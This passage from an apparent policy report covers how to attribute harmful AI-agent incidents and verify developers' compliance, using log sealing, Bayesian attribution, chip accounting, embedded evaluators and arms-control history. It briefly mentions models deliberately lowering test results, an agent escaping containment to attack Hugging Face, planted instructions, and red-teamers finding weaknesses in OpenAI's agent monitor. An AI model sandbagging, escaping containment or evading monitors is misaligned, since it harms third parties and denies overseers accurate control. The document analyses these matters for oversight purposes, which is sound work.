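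The company continuously publishes hashes of its log and discloses the contents only under a legal process. It therefore keeps its trade secrets but cannot rewrite the record later without detection. The hashes are also small enough to keep for years. This would help investigators because the European Union's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for only six months, and an intrusion can go unnoticed for longer than that.

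A witness cannot record what bypasses it, and a company that controls every witness in its own systems could falsify all their records. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this inside a single organisation, so they want independent witnesses in several, such as the model provider, the company that supplies the agent's tools and the company that deployed the agent. A false record in one would then contradict the records in another.

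Reconstruction must also establish which agents caused the harm. Suppose that one of three agents sent a malicious file, and either of the others would have sent it if the first had not. An investigator who replays the incident without the first agent sees the same harm, and might wrongly conclude that the first agent did not cause it. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect *attribution laundering*. They propose replaying the incident without the first agent while also keeping the other two from sending the file, since neither sent it in the actual incident. The harm does not occur in this replay, which shows that the first agent was a cause.

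They also propose a measure of how far the harm came from the combination of agents. Let v be the reduction in the probability of harm when the replay leaves out an agent or a group. The measure is

ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents).

In the example, removing all three agents prevents the harm but removing any one does not, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the agents had worked in a chain, where removing any one would have prevented the harm, ρ would be (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 indicates that no single agent was decisive and that the investigator needs to examine the company's whole system.

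HANSARD would report separately which events caused the harm, how much responsibility each agent bears, and which person or company is accountable for the agents. Accountability depends on who could have foreseen the harm and intervened. Each finding would carry a grade that limits what the investigator may claim.

| Grade | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the records | A hypothesis |
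| E1 | Records from one witness, with proof that they are unaltered and complete | What the records contain |
| E2 | The same, plus replays that support a cause | What caused the harm |
| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | Which person or company was behind it |

Under this grading, an investigator could not name a company merely because its logs looked suspicious. But the grading is probably too strict when a company confesses, because even an undisputed admission would rank as E0 without sealed records.

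Sardianos and colleagues have designed HANSARD but not built or tested it. They do not know what it would cost at full scale, or how ρ behaves when agents are only partly interchangeable. Replay may also fail if the developer of a closed model changes it without notice. In that case, their rule is to withhold E2, which also rules out E3. An investigator would therefore need the developer to preserve the exact version that was running.

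### Imitation and other rival explanations

Even complete records from one developer do not rule out every other explanation. A third party may have copied the developer's habits to shift the blame, or planted instructions for the developer's agent to follow. A customer, or somebody with a customer's stolen password, may have been running the agent. The agent's inputs can reveal planted instructions, and payment and login records can help identify the person behind an account. Imitation is harder to rule out because an imitator forges the traces left outside the developer's systems.

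In April 2015, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Most observers blamed the Islamic State. By June, the security company FireEye had traced the attack to a group linked to the Russian government by examining the attackers' servers, malicious code and timestamps. Davis and colleagues warn that attackers can forge these clues too, and will put the most effort into forging whichever one investigators trust most. Another group, known as Cloud Atlas, left Arabic text, Hindi characters and a document from a Spanish speaker's computer, probably to confuse investigators.

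In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, the head of a security company says that AI can help attackers copy another group's style, language and choice of servers, which used to take considerable skill. This is an opinion offered without data. AI agents may be especially easy to impersonate, because anyone can now put "oai" in a username or reuse the strings that researchers found on the German wiki. Such clues were stronger evidence before the researchers published them, so an investigator should record when each one became public.

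Probabilities show how much imitation matters. Suppose that an agent has broken into a hospital's network and that Alder, Birch and Cedar are equally likely to be responsible. The outside traces resemble Alder's earlier activity. Such traces would appear with a probability of 0.9 if Alder were responsible and 0.1 if either of the others were. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Alder did it is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.82.

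Now suppose that Birch might have imitated Alder, so that the same traces would appear with a probability of 0.5 if Birch were responsible. Alder's probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.60. The investigator then searches Alder's logs. A matching session would turn up with a probability of 0.95 if Alder were responsible and 0.01 otherwise. If the search finds one, Alder's probability becomes

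(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.01) = 0.99.

This depends on the logs being authentic, which matters even more when the search finds nothing. If Alder's logs are complete, the lack of a match lowers the probability that Alder was responsible from 0.60 to 0.07 and makes Birch the main suspect. But suppose a guilty Alder would have deleted the session with probability 0.8. The chance of finding no match if Alder did it is then 0.81 instead of 0.05, and the probability that Alder was responsible falls only to 0.55.

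| Evidence | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that resemble Alder's | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The same traces, if Birch may have imitated Alder | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| A match in Alder's authentic logs | 0.99 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| No match, and the logs are complete | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| No match, but Alder may have deleted it | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

An innocent developer therefore benefits from records that outsiders can check, because its denial alone is almost no evidence of innocence. The investigator also has to list every plausible culprit. In the first calculation, adding a fourth suspect as likely as Birch or Cedar would have lowered the probability that Alder was responsible from 0.82 to 0.75. If Birch had rented Alder's model for the attack, the match in Alder's logs would be genuine but would point to the wrong developer.

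### Proposals for an independent attribution organisation

Cybersecurity specialists proposed independent attribution bodies years before the incidents of 2026. Microsoft wanted an intergovernmental one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Microsoft also paid for a RAND study, which instead proposed a body without governments. CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* reports that the study's lead author thought including them would be too difficult politically.

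Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations in many countries. A victim would ask for an investigation, and the consortium would choose which cases to take. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would examine the evidence while other members challenged its initial findings. The parties could respond before publication. The consortium would include its level of confidence and any dissent in the report, but it would not enforce anything.

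The RAND study argues for excluding states because they often refuse to publish their evidence, they make accusations for political purposes, and they would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations.

Davis and colleagues accept that some attacks can only be traced with intelligence that states will not share, and say the consortium should announce when it cannot reach a finding for that reason. They add that private investigators have often traced attacks without such intelligence. In 2013, for instance, the security company Mandiant linked a long series of thefts to a unit of the Chinese army. China called the accusation groundless, but it would hardly have found a government accusation based on secret evidence more convincing. Published evidence can at least persuade third parties. Davis and colleagues cite the Dutch-led investigation into the downing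 of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, whose findings won wide acceptance although Russia denied them.

When an incident involves an AI agent, the most important evidence is usually in a provider's logs. An investigator who can examine those logs has less need for intercepted messages or informants. But the RAND consortium would have no right to see the logs. It would rely on the victim's consent and on whatever others chose to share. That suits an ordinary cyberattack, where much of the evidence is on the victim's network. If a developer refused to share its logs, the consortium would be left with the victim's records and public traces, much as the volunteers were in 2026.

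Nobody had set up a full attribution body by 2020. The closest was the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in 2019 with support from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation and planned to coordinate investigations of major cyberattacks. Shany and Schmitt held workshops on creating an attribution body and concluded that states with strong cyber capabilities had little interest in one, because they trusted their own investigators, allies and sanctions. States with weaker capabilities were more receptive. Governments could divide the same way over AI, since those that host the leading developers can already demand records from them and other governments mostly cannot.

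Governments also disagree about how much evidence is enough. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a report on a Chinese-European dialogue, finds that both sides want states to substantiate their accusations but differ on how strict the requirements should be. An attribution body with members from rival states would have to agree on a standard of evidence before its first case, while nobody yet knows whom a strict standard would favour.

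### The powers an investigator needs

An investigator of AI incidents needs at least four powers. The RAND consortium would have been free to publish its findings, but it could not have compelled anyone to preserve, search or hand over records:

1. **To order the preservation of records.** Developers, cloud providers and operators would have to keep their logs, and the version of the model that was running, as soon as an investigation opens. The investigator should not have to prove anything first, because companies may delete the records before an outsider has enough evidence to name a suspect.
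2. **To require every plausible developer to search its logs.** The investigator's staff should watch the search or repeat it. Asking all of them avoids accusing one in advance, and the results from Birch and Cedar help to test the case against Alder.
3. **To examine original records and question staff.** Summaries chosen by the developer are not enough. The investigator must be able to compare the logs with records held elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's bills, and have the developer rerun the model under supervision.
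4. **To publish its findings without the developer's approval.** The report should state the investigator's confidence and name anyone who refused to cooperate. Trade secrets and personal data can stay confidential, but the developer should not decide what falls under those headings, as OpenAI largely could in the METR and Redwood review.

None of these powers lets the investigator punish the developer for the incident. But a developer that expects its logs to incriminate it will refuse to open them unless it would be penalized for refusing, so the investigator's orders must be enforceable, either by a government with authority over the company or through a contract with real penalties. American and Chinese developers could be subject to the same investigation only if both governments made those orders binding.

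## How to check whether developers keep the rules

Unlike someone investigating an incident, a verifier often starts without knowing whether anything has happened, because a developer can break a rule without harming anyone or leaving traces outside its own systems. The verifier therefore has to ask developers what they are doing, check whether their answers are true, and look for anything they left out. The difficulty depends largely on how the rival developers wrote the rule.

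### What makes a rule checkable

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar are considering three rules. The first limits how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. The second requires every developer to run agreed safety tests on a model before releasing it. The third requires developers to contain their agents during training so that the agents cannot act on outside systems.

A limit on computing power is attractive because a verifier can count chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that advanced AI depends on large, visible clusters of chips and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. But to show that Birch kept to the limit, the verifier has to show that Birch had no other chips doing forbidden work anywhere. The limit also becomes less effective over time, since better algorithms let a developer train an equally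 capable model with less computing power.

When a rule requires a test, the verifier must confirm that the model Birch released is the one that was tested, without exposing the model to the testers or the test questions to Birch. These are mostly engineering problems. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) regard the quality of the tests as a harder, scientific problem. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and a developer, or even the model itself, may deliberately lower the test results. Birch could therefore obey the rule and still release a dangerous model.

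Containment is the hardest rule to check from outside. A few badly configured machines can break it within an hour, whereas most chip-monitoring methods look for thousands of chips running for months. The verifier would need to see network settings, monitoring alerts and how staff responded to them. Counting chips would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff received an alert before the Hugging Face attack and let the run continue.

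Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, identify four claims that a verifier has to confirm:

1. The developer used its chips as it declared.
2. The declared work complies with the rules.
3. The developer did no other large-scale work in its known data centres.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large, scattered stocks of chips.

A developer that wanted to cheat would falsify whichever claim the verifier checks least well, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check. Enforcing a limit on computing power depends on all four claims, while enforcing a required test on a declared model depends mainly on the first two.

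### Counting chips and accounting for their work

The simplest first step is a register of AI chips. Governments declare which data centres hold them, inspectors check the identity numbers of a random sample, and cameras show whether anyone moves them. This reveals where the chips are and how many exist, but not what they are computing. New chips are fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are harder to find, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because these look much like other industrial buildings from above and a single training run can be split across several of them.

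Chips could also report their own locations. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and estimate its distance from how long the reply took. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so the method fails if anyone can extract the key and use it elsewhere.

A verifier can check what the chips are doing through *compute accounting*, which compares the work a developer declares with the total its chips could have done. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms declared jobs that took 6.8 million, only 0.4 million remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden run that needs 2 million. In practice, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the verifier has to judge whether repeated calculations explain the difference.

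The verifier also has to confirm that the declared jobs took place. It can repeat random segments of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. The developer would have to send the centre its most valuable secrets (its model, code and data), but the centre would release only a verdict. Building a data centre that two rival states trust with those secrets may be harder than repeating the calculations.

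A cruder method limits the connections between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while dozens or a few hundred are enough to run a finished model for users. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow links between them, without needing to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if states need an agreement soon. However, it could hamper permitted work with images and video, and new ways of training over slow connections could make it ineffective.

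### Checks built into the hardware or attached to it

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims by itself.

The first layer is security features inside the AI chips. *Secure boot* prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, and the approved software could keep signed records of every job. *Confidential computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data while seeing only the result, so a verifier could test a developer's secret model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit.

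These features reveal the most about what a chip is doing, but the developer being checked possesses the chip and may have a state's backing. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. If existing chips prove too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The second layer uses *network taps*, separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. The verifier compares the sample with what the declared job should have produced. Taps can come from a supplier the verifier trusts and can be added to existing chips, though the most thorough versions would require new hardware around the chips. Someone could use a tap to spy on the developer, so both sides would have to inspect the same simple design, and the developer would control how much data the device could send out.

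A related design puts a secure processor in a sealed box with the AI chip. The processor could monitor the chip or block it from running a forbidden job, which would enforce the rules as well as check compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, because whoever controlled the processors could otherwise switch off a rival's chips.

The third layer measures power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. These readings expose little about a model, but they are imprecise, and a well-funded developer could probably disguise one kind of work as another. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would record the power pattern of an approved job, then leave and watch the readings for changes. Sensors work best alongside compute accounting, since they help estimate the chips' total work.

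### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The remaining layers rely on how hard it is to keep many people quiet. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Under a *whistleblower* programme, employees could confidentially read parts of their employer's declarations and report anything false. Verifiers could also meet regularly with many employees, which would make it harder to identify the one who talked. Scher and Thiergart also propose offering asylum to people who report their own governments. These methods could also help check containment, because engineers know whether their colleagues ignore alerts.

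Verifiers can interview staff, who may not want to reveal anything, and compare their answers. An agreed list of topics can keep trade secrets out of the discussion. Interviews are not reliable against a small, loyal team, and they will become less effective if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people know about a project.

Employees who speak to outsiders also need protection from their employers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a verifier cannot rely on staff who don't know what they are allowed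 to tell it.

The last layer is *national intelligence*, including spies, intercepted messages and satellite images. It needs no consent and can find activity that a developer never declared, but other states may be unable to check the findings. Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on rivals to watch each other, for example by trusting the United States and China to catch each other's violations. That seems reasonable unless the two rivals share an interest in staying silent.

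### How ready the checks are

The times below are mostly Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024 for research and development. They assume that governments grant the necessary access.

| Check | What it observes | Risk to trade secrets | Exists today? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Number, identity and location of chips | Low | Yes, as a method | Under 1 year |
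| Location signals | Rough location of a chip | Low | Not securely | 2–4 years |
| Re-running declared jobs | Whether a declared training run took place | High if the trusted centre leaks | No complete system | 1–5 years |
| Limits on links between chips | Whether groups of chips could train together | Low | Yes, with existing equipment | Under 1 year |
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip used | Low if secure, high if broken | Yes, but probably breakable | At least 2 years; perhaps 3–5 for redesigned chips |
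| Network taps and sealed processors | Data passing between chips, or a chip's work | High if misused | Not in their strongest form | 2–5 years for sealed processors |
| Power and other sensors | Physical signs of a chip's activity | Low, apart from any code access | Sensors do, but the analysis is incomplete | Under 2 years for matching power patterns |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Moderate; agreed topics limit it | Yes | Under 1 year |
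| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can find | High | Yes | Under 1 year for satellite images |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing hardware checks that states could use on each other range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues found little work under way in early 2025 on the problems they list, and mention grants of only $4.1 million in 2024 for sealed processors and related designs.

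Greater access can partly make up for missing technology, since an inspector who is allowed to read the code has less need for a secure chip. States that wanted an agreement in 2027 could therefore start with registers, inspections, limited connections and interviews. These measures would support a limit on computing power better than they would support a duty of containment.

There was a small field test of containment in 2026. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A verifier that accepted OpenAI's alerts as a complete record would have missed anything the system failed to flag because of those weaknesses.

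### Combining several checks

Suppose Birch is secretly training a model above the agreed limit, and four checks each have a 0.4 chance of catching it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 0.87.

Now suppose that all four checks rely on the same list of data centres, and that 30% of the time a fault in the list makes all of them useless. The detection rate falls to 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61. Adding more checks that rely on the list can never raise the rate above 0.70. A fifth check of the same strength would raise it to only 0.65 if it relied on the list, but to 0.77 if it did not. A verifier with four kinds of sensor might therefore gain more from a whistleblower programme than from a fifth sensor. Whistleblowers could also report colleagues who tamper with the other checks.

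The 0.87 figure also applies only where all four checks can detect the violation. If only one of them could detect a hidden data centre, Birch would train its model there, and the chance of detection would be only 0.4.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a compliant developer 5% of the time, four independent checks will raise at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Requiring two checks to agree reduces this to 1.4%, but lowers the chance of catching a violation from 87% to 52%. In the repeated game between Alder and Birch, both approaches happen to deter cheating once patience reaches about 0.67. But at a patience of 0.9, the average payoff from compliance is 2.78 when two checks must agree and only 1.75 when one is enough, because fewer false alarms interrupt cooperation. A single alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to ask questions or send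 an inspector than as grounds for punishment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most evaluators have worked from outside the developer and seen what it chose to send them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report. This let them test Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not browse its systems for problems nobody had mentioned.

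In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might pass secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch them work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

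Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, describes them in detail.

| Evaluator | Company | Work and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and access like that of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; narrow redactions |
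| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
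| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses the internal workings of models | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what a verifier of containment would need. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly challenge redactions without revealing the redacted material. The access excludes legally privileged material, which could be a problem because lawyers often direct a company's investigation after an incident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that limit what each of its staff may see.

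OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. As thezvi points out, the engagements are short, and the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and may speak only to certain staff. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three dismissed researchers also think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI says it designed the terms with input from the evaluators, to balance access with security and independence. Both sides call some of this work a first phase or a pilot. The projects may well find dangerous behaviour in models, but for now they are more research into AI safety than verification of rules.

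Even METR has access at Anthropic only because the company invited it. An evaluator for a common body would need similar access at every developer, and no developer could be allowed to withdraw that access after a bad report. The evaluator would also need separate teams if the companies insisted that nobody work at two of them at once. A shared tester such as Irregular could compare several companies' models, but it would not see how each company runs its training.

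### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will also pay one evaluator, Faculty, directly. Faculty's owner, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, though they would still depend on Anthropic for access.

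The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the conflict of interest would remain even if governments licensed the evaluators. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he examines proposals for licensed private verifiers that compete for developers' business. Supporters say these firms would understand AI better than a government agency could and that competition would keep their methods current. Weil replies that developers would shop for the most lenient verifier, as issuers of securities shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

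Supporters answer that the state could withdraw the licence of a verifier that was too easy on its clients. Weil objects that the state would need its own experts to recognise lenient work, and that if it had them it would have much less reason to use private verifiers. This objection goes too far, since a small public office could re-examine a sample of audits without carrying them all out.

Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to certify the safety of electrical and other products. Weil notes that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments because they paid when buildings burned. Today the manufacturers' customers want safe products for themselves. An AI agent, by contrast, may harm a company that never bought anything from the agent's developer.

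Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, set a premium and demand changes as a condition of cover. The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money on claims.

The proposal raises several practical objections, which Weil answers:

- **Insurers have no loss history to price from.** They covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without one, and can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess.
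- **AI changes too fast for an insurance policy.** Policies could run for a year, with a new assessment after a major training run or the release of a model's weights.
- **No insurer could pay for a catastrophe.** Weil accepts this and proposes public oversight for such risks, government backstops, and rules that make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster caused by one. He also argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment, would reduce the worst risks too.

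Insurance would suit a duty to contain AI agents better than a limit on computing power, because a developer that secretly exceeds the limit may harm nobody and generate no claims. Even for containment, an insurer pays only when the victim can trace the agent and prove the loss, so careless developers would look like good risks if agents were hard to trace. A state project might have no private insurer. For rules without insurable losses, developers could pay into a common fund and let a body outside the industry assign the evaluators. Each developer would still help pay for its own inspection, but could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

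## How earlier international regimes handled disputed violations

Governments have accused one another of secretly building atomic bombs, leaking anthrax from a weapons laboratory, gassing civilians and shooting down airliners. The accused government usually denied it, which no developer did in the firmly attributed incidents of 2026, so these older disputes show how international bodies deal with a suspect who blames somebody else. To compare them, it helps to ask who found the facts, who ruled, who punished, and who could block the result.

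### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up once an international system of control was working. In his speech, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, and license and inspect the rest.

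Under Baruch's plan, only the Authority would have been allowed to run a plant that made bomb material. This would have simplified fact-finding, because inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have needed to ask what it was for. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, since inspectors who understood less than the violators could miss a violation. He proposed penalties for illegally possessing a bomb, running an unlicensed plant, or interfering with the Authority's work, so a country could not escape punishment just by keeping inspectors out.

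The UN Charter lets the Security Council impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members objects. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He thought there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. He did not say which body would rule on an accusation or whose forces would carry out the punishment.

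According to Time's *International*, delegates privately called the clause banning vetoes "unrealistic". By December, Time's *Atomic Age* reports, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had voiced displeasure at American inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate decision. The commission nevertheless adopted its report, including the veto ban, on 30 December. Kihss (1946), in *1946*, gives the vote as ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Department of Energy's *International Control*, an official American history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. In June 1948 the US State Department was still working out how to avoid a "double veto" in the Council, in which a permanent member first vetoes the claim that a question is procedural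 and then vetoes the question itself.

The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first. A 1949 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records the Soviet complaint that the American plan made abolition depend on difficult and time-consuming conditions. Soviet leaders eventually offered inspection too, but within the Security Council system, where they had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* discusses documents suggesting that this was partly a debating position. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet side appeared to oppose verification altogether. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for him, was later certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

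The plan would therefore probably have failed even without the veto clause. It is also unclear what the clause would have achieved. If the Authority had caught the Soviet Union building a bomb, the other powers might have needed a war to punish it, whatever the voting rules.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks what countries declare about the nuclear industries they run. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept *safeguards* on all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

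The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries, decides by majority vote whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, and no member can veto the finding. The Board can withhold the agency's help, and it reports the case to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or force unless a permanent member vetoes them.

Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s because inspectors checked the material it had declared and found it all there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, Security Council resolution 687 gave inspectors much wider access. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. Iraq had cheated where nobody was checking, as Birch would with a hidden data centre. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying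 enrichment equipment away. In September, Iraqi officials held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found documents about weapon design.

North Korea was a harder case because it had not lost a war. In 1992 it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Plutonium changes composition at a known rate as it ages, and samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. American satellite photographs pointed to two concealed sites where nuclear waste might have revealed the total amount. When the IAEA demanded access in February 1993, North Korea refused, said the sites were military, and accused the agency of relying on a hostile country's intelligence. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

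The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the treaty but did not impose sanctions, which China opposed. North Korea then suspended its withdrawal and negotiated with the United States. Their 1994 deal postponed the disputed inspections for years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and the Council did not impose sanctions until after it tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had shown that the declaration was false but never learned the true amount. An investigator of AI incidents could similarly find a gap in a developer's log but never learn what was missing.

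The agency's members responded to both cases with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in 1997. Countries that accept it must also declare related research, equipment manufacturing and uranium mines. Inspectors may take environmental samples and visit any building on a nuclear site, in some cases at two hours' notice. The protocol is voluntary, though more than 140 countries have brought it into force. North Korea never signed it, and Iran signed but has not ratified it, so the countries that other governments suspect most are not obliged to accept the strongest inspections.

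An accuser may disregard inspectors' findings even when they are accurate. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He added that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks, and their own search later found that Iraq had not revived the programme.

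### The Biological Weapons Convention and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of a violation may ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which can order an investigation unless a permanent member vetoes it.

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, had taken the hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, heard Soviet doctors present the meat explanation in 1988 and thought it plausible. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980 but never brought a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union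 had a veto.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the KGB showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson's team was able to visit the city and map where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line. An investigator could have drawn much of this map in 1979 with a list of victims and their addresses.

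False accusations are also hard to settle without an inspectorate. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a poison that fell as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen and looked like the droppings of wild bees, but American officials did not withdraw the accusation.

Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets in arms control generally. In 2022 Russia brought the first formal complaint under the convention, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation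 in the UN Security Council, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it. The United States could have vetoed the investigation even if a majority had supported it.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own inspectors. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared stockpile for destruction, but chemical attacks continued. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) of the UN and the OPCW to identify those responsible.

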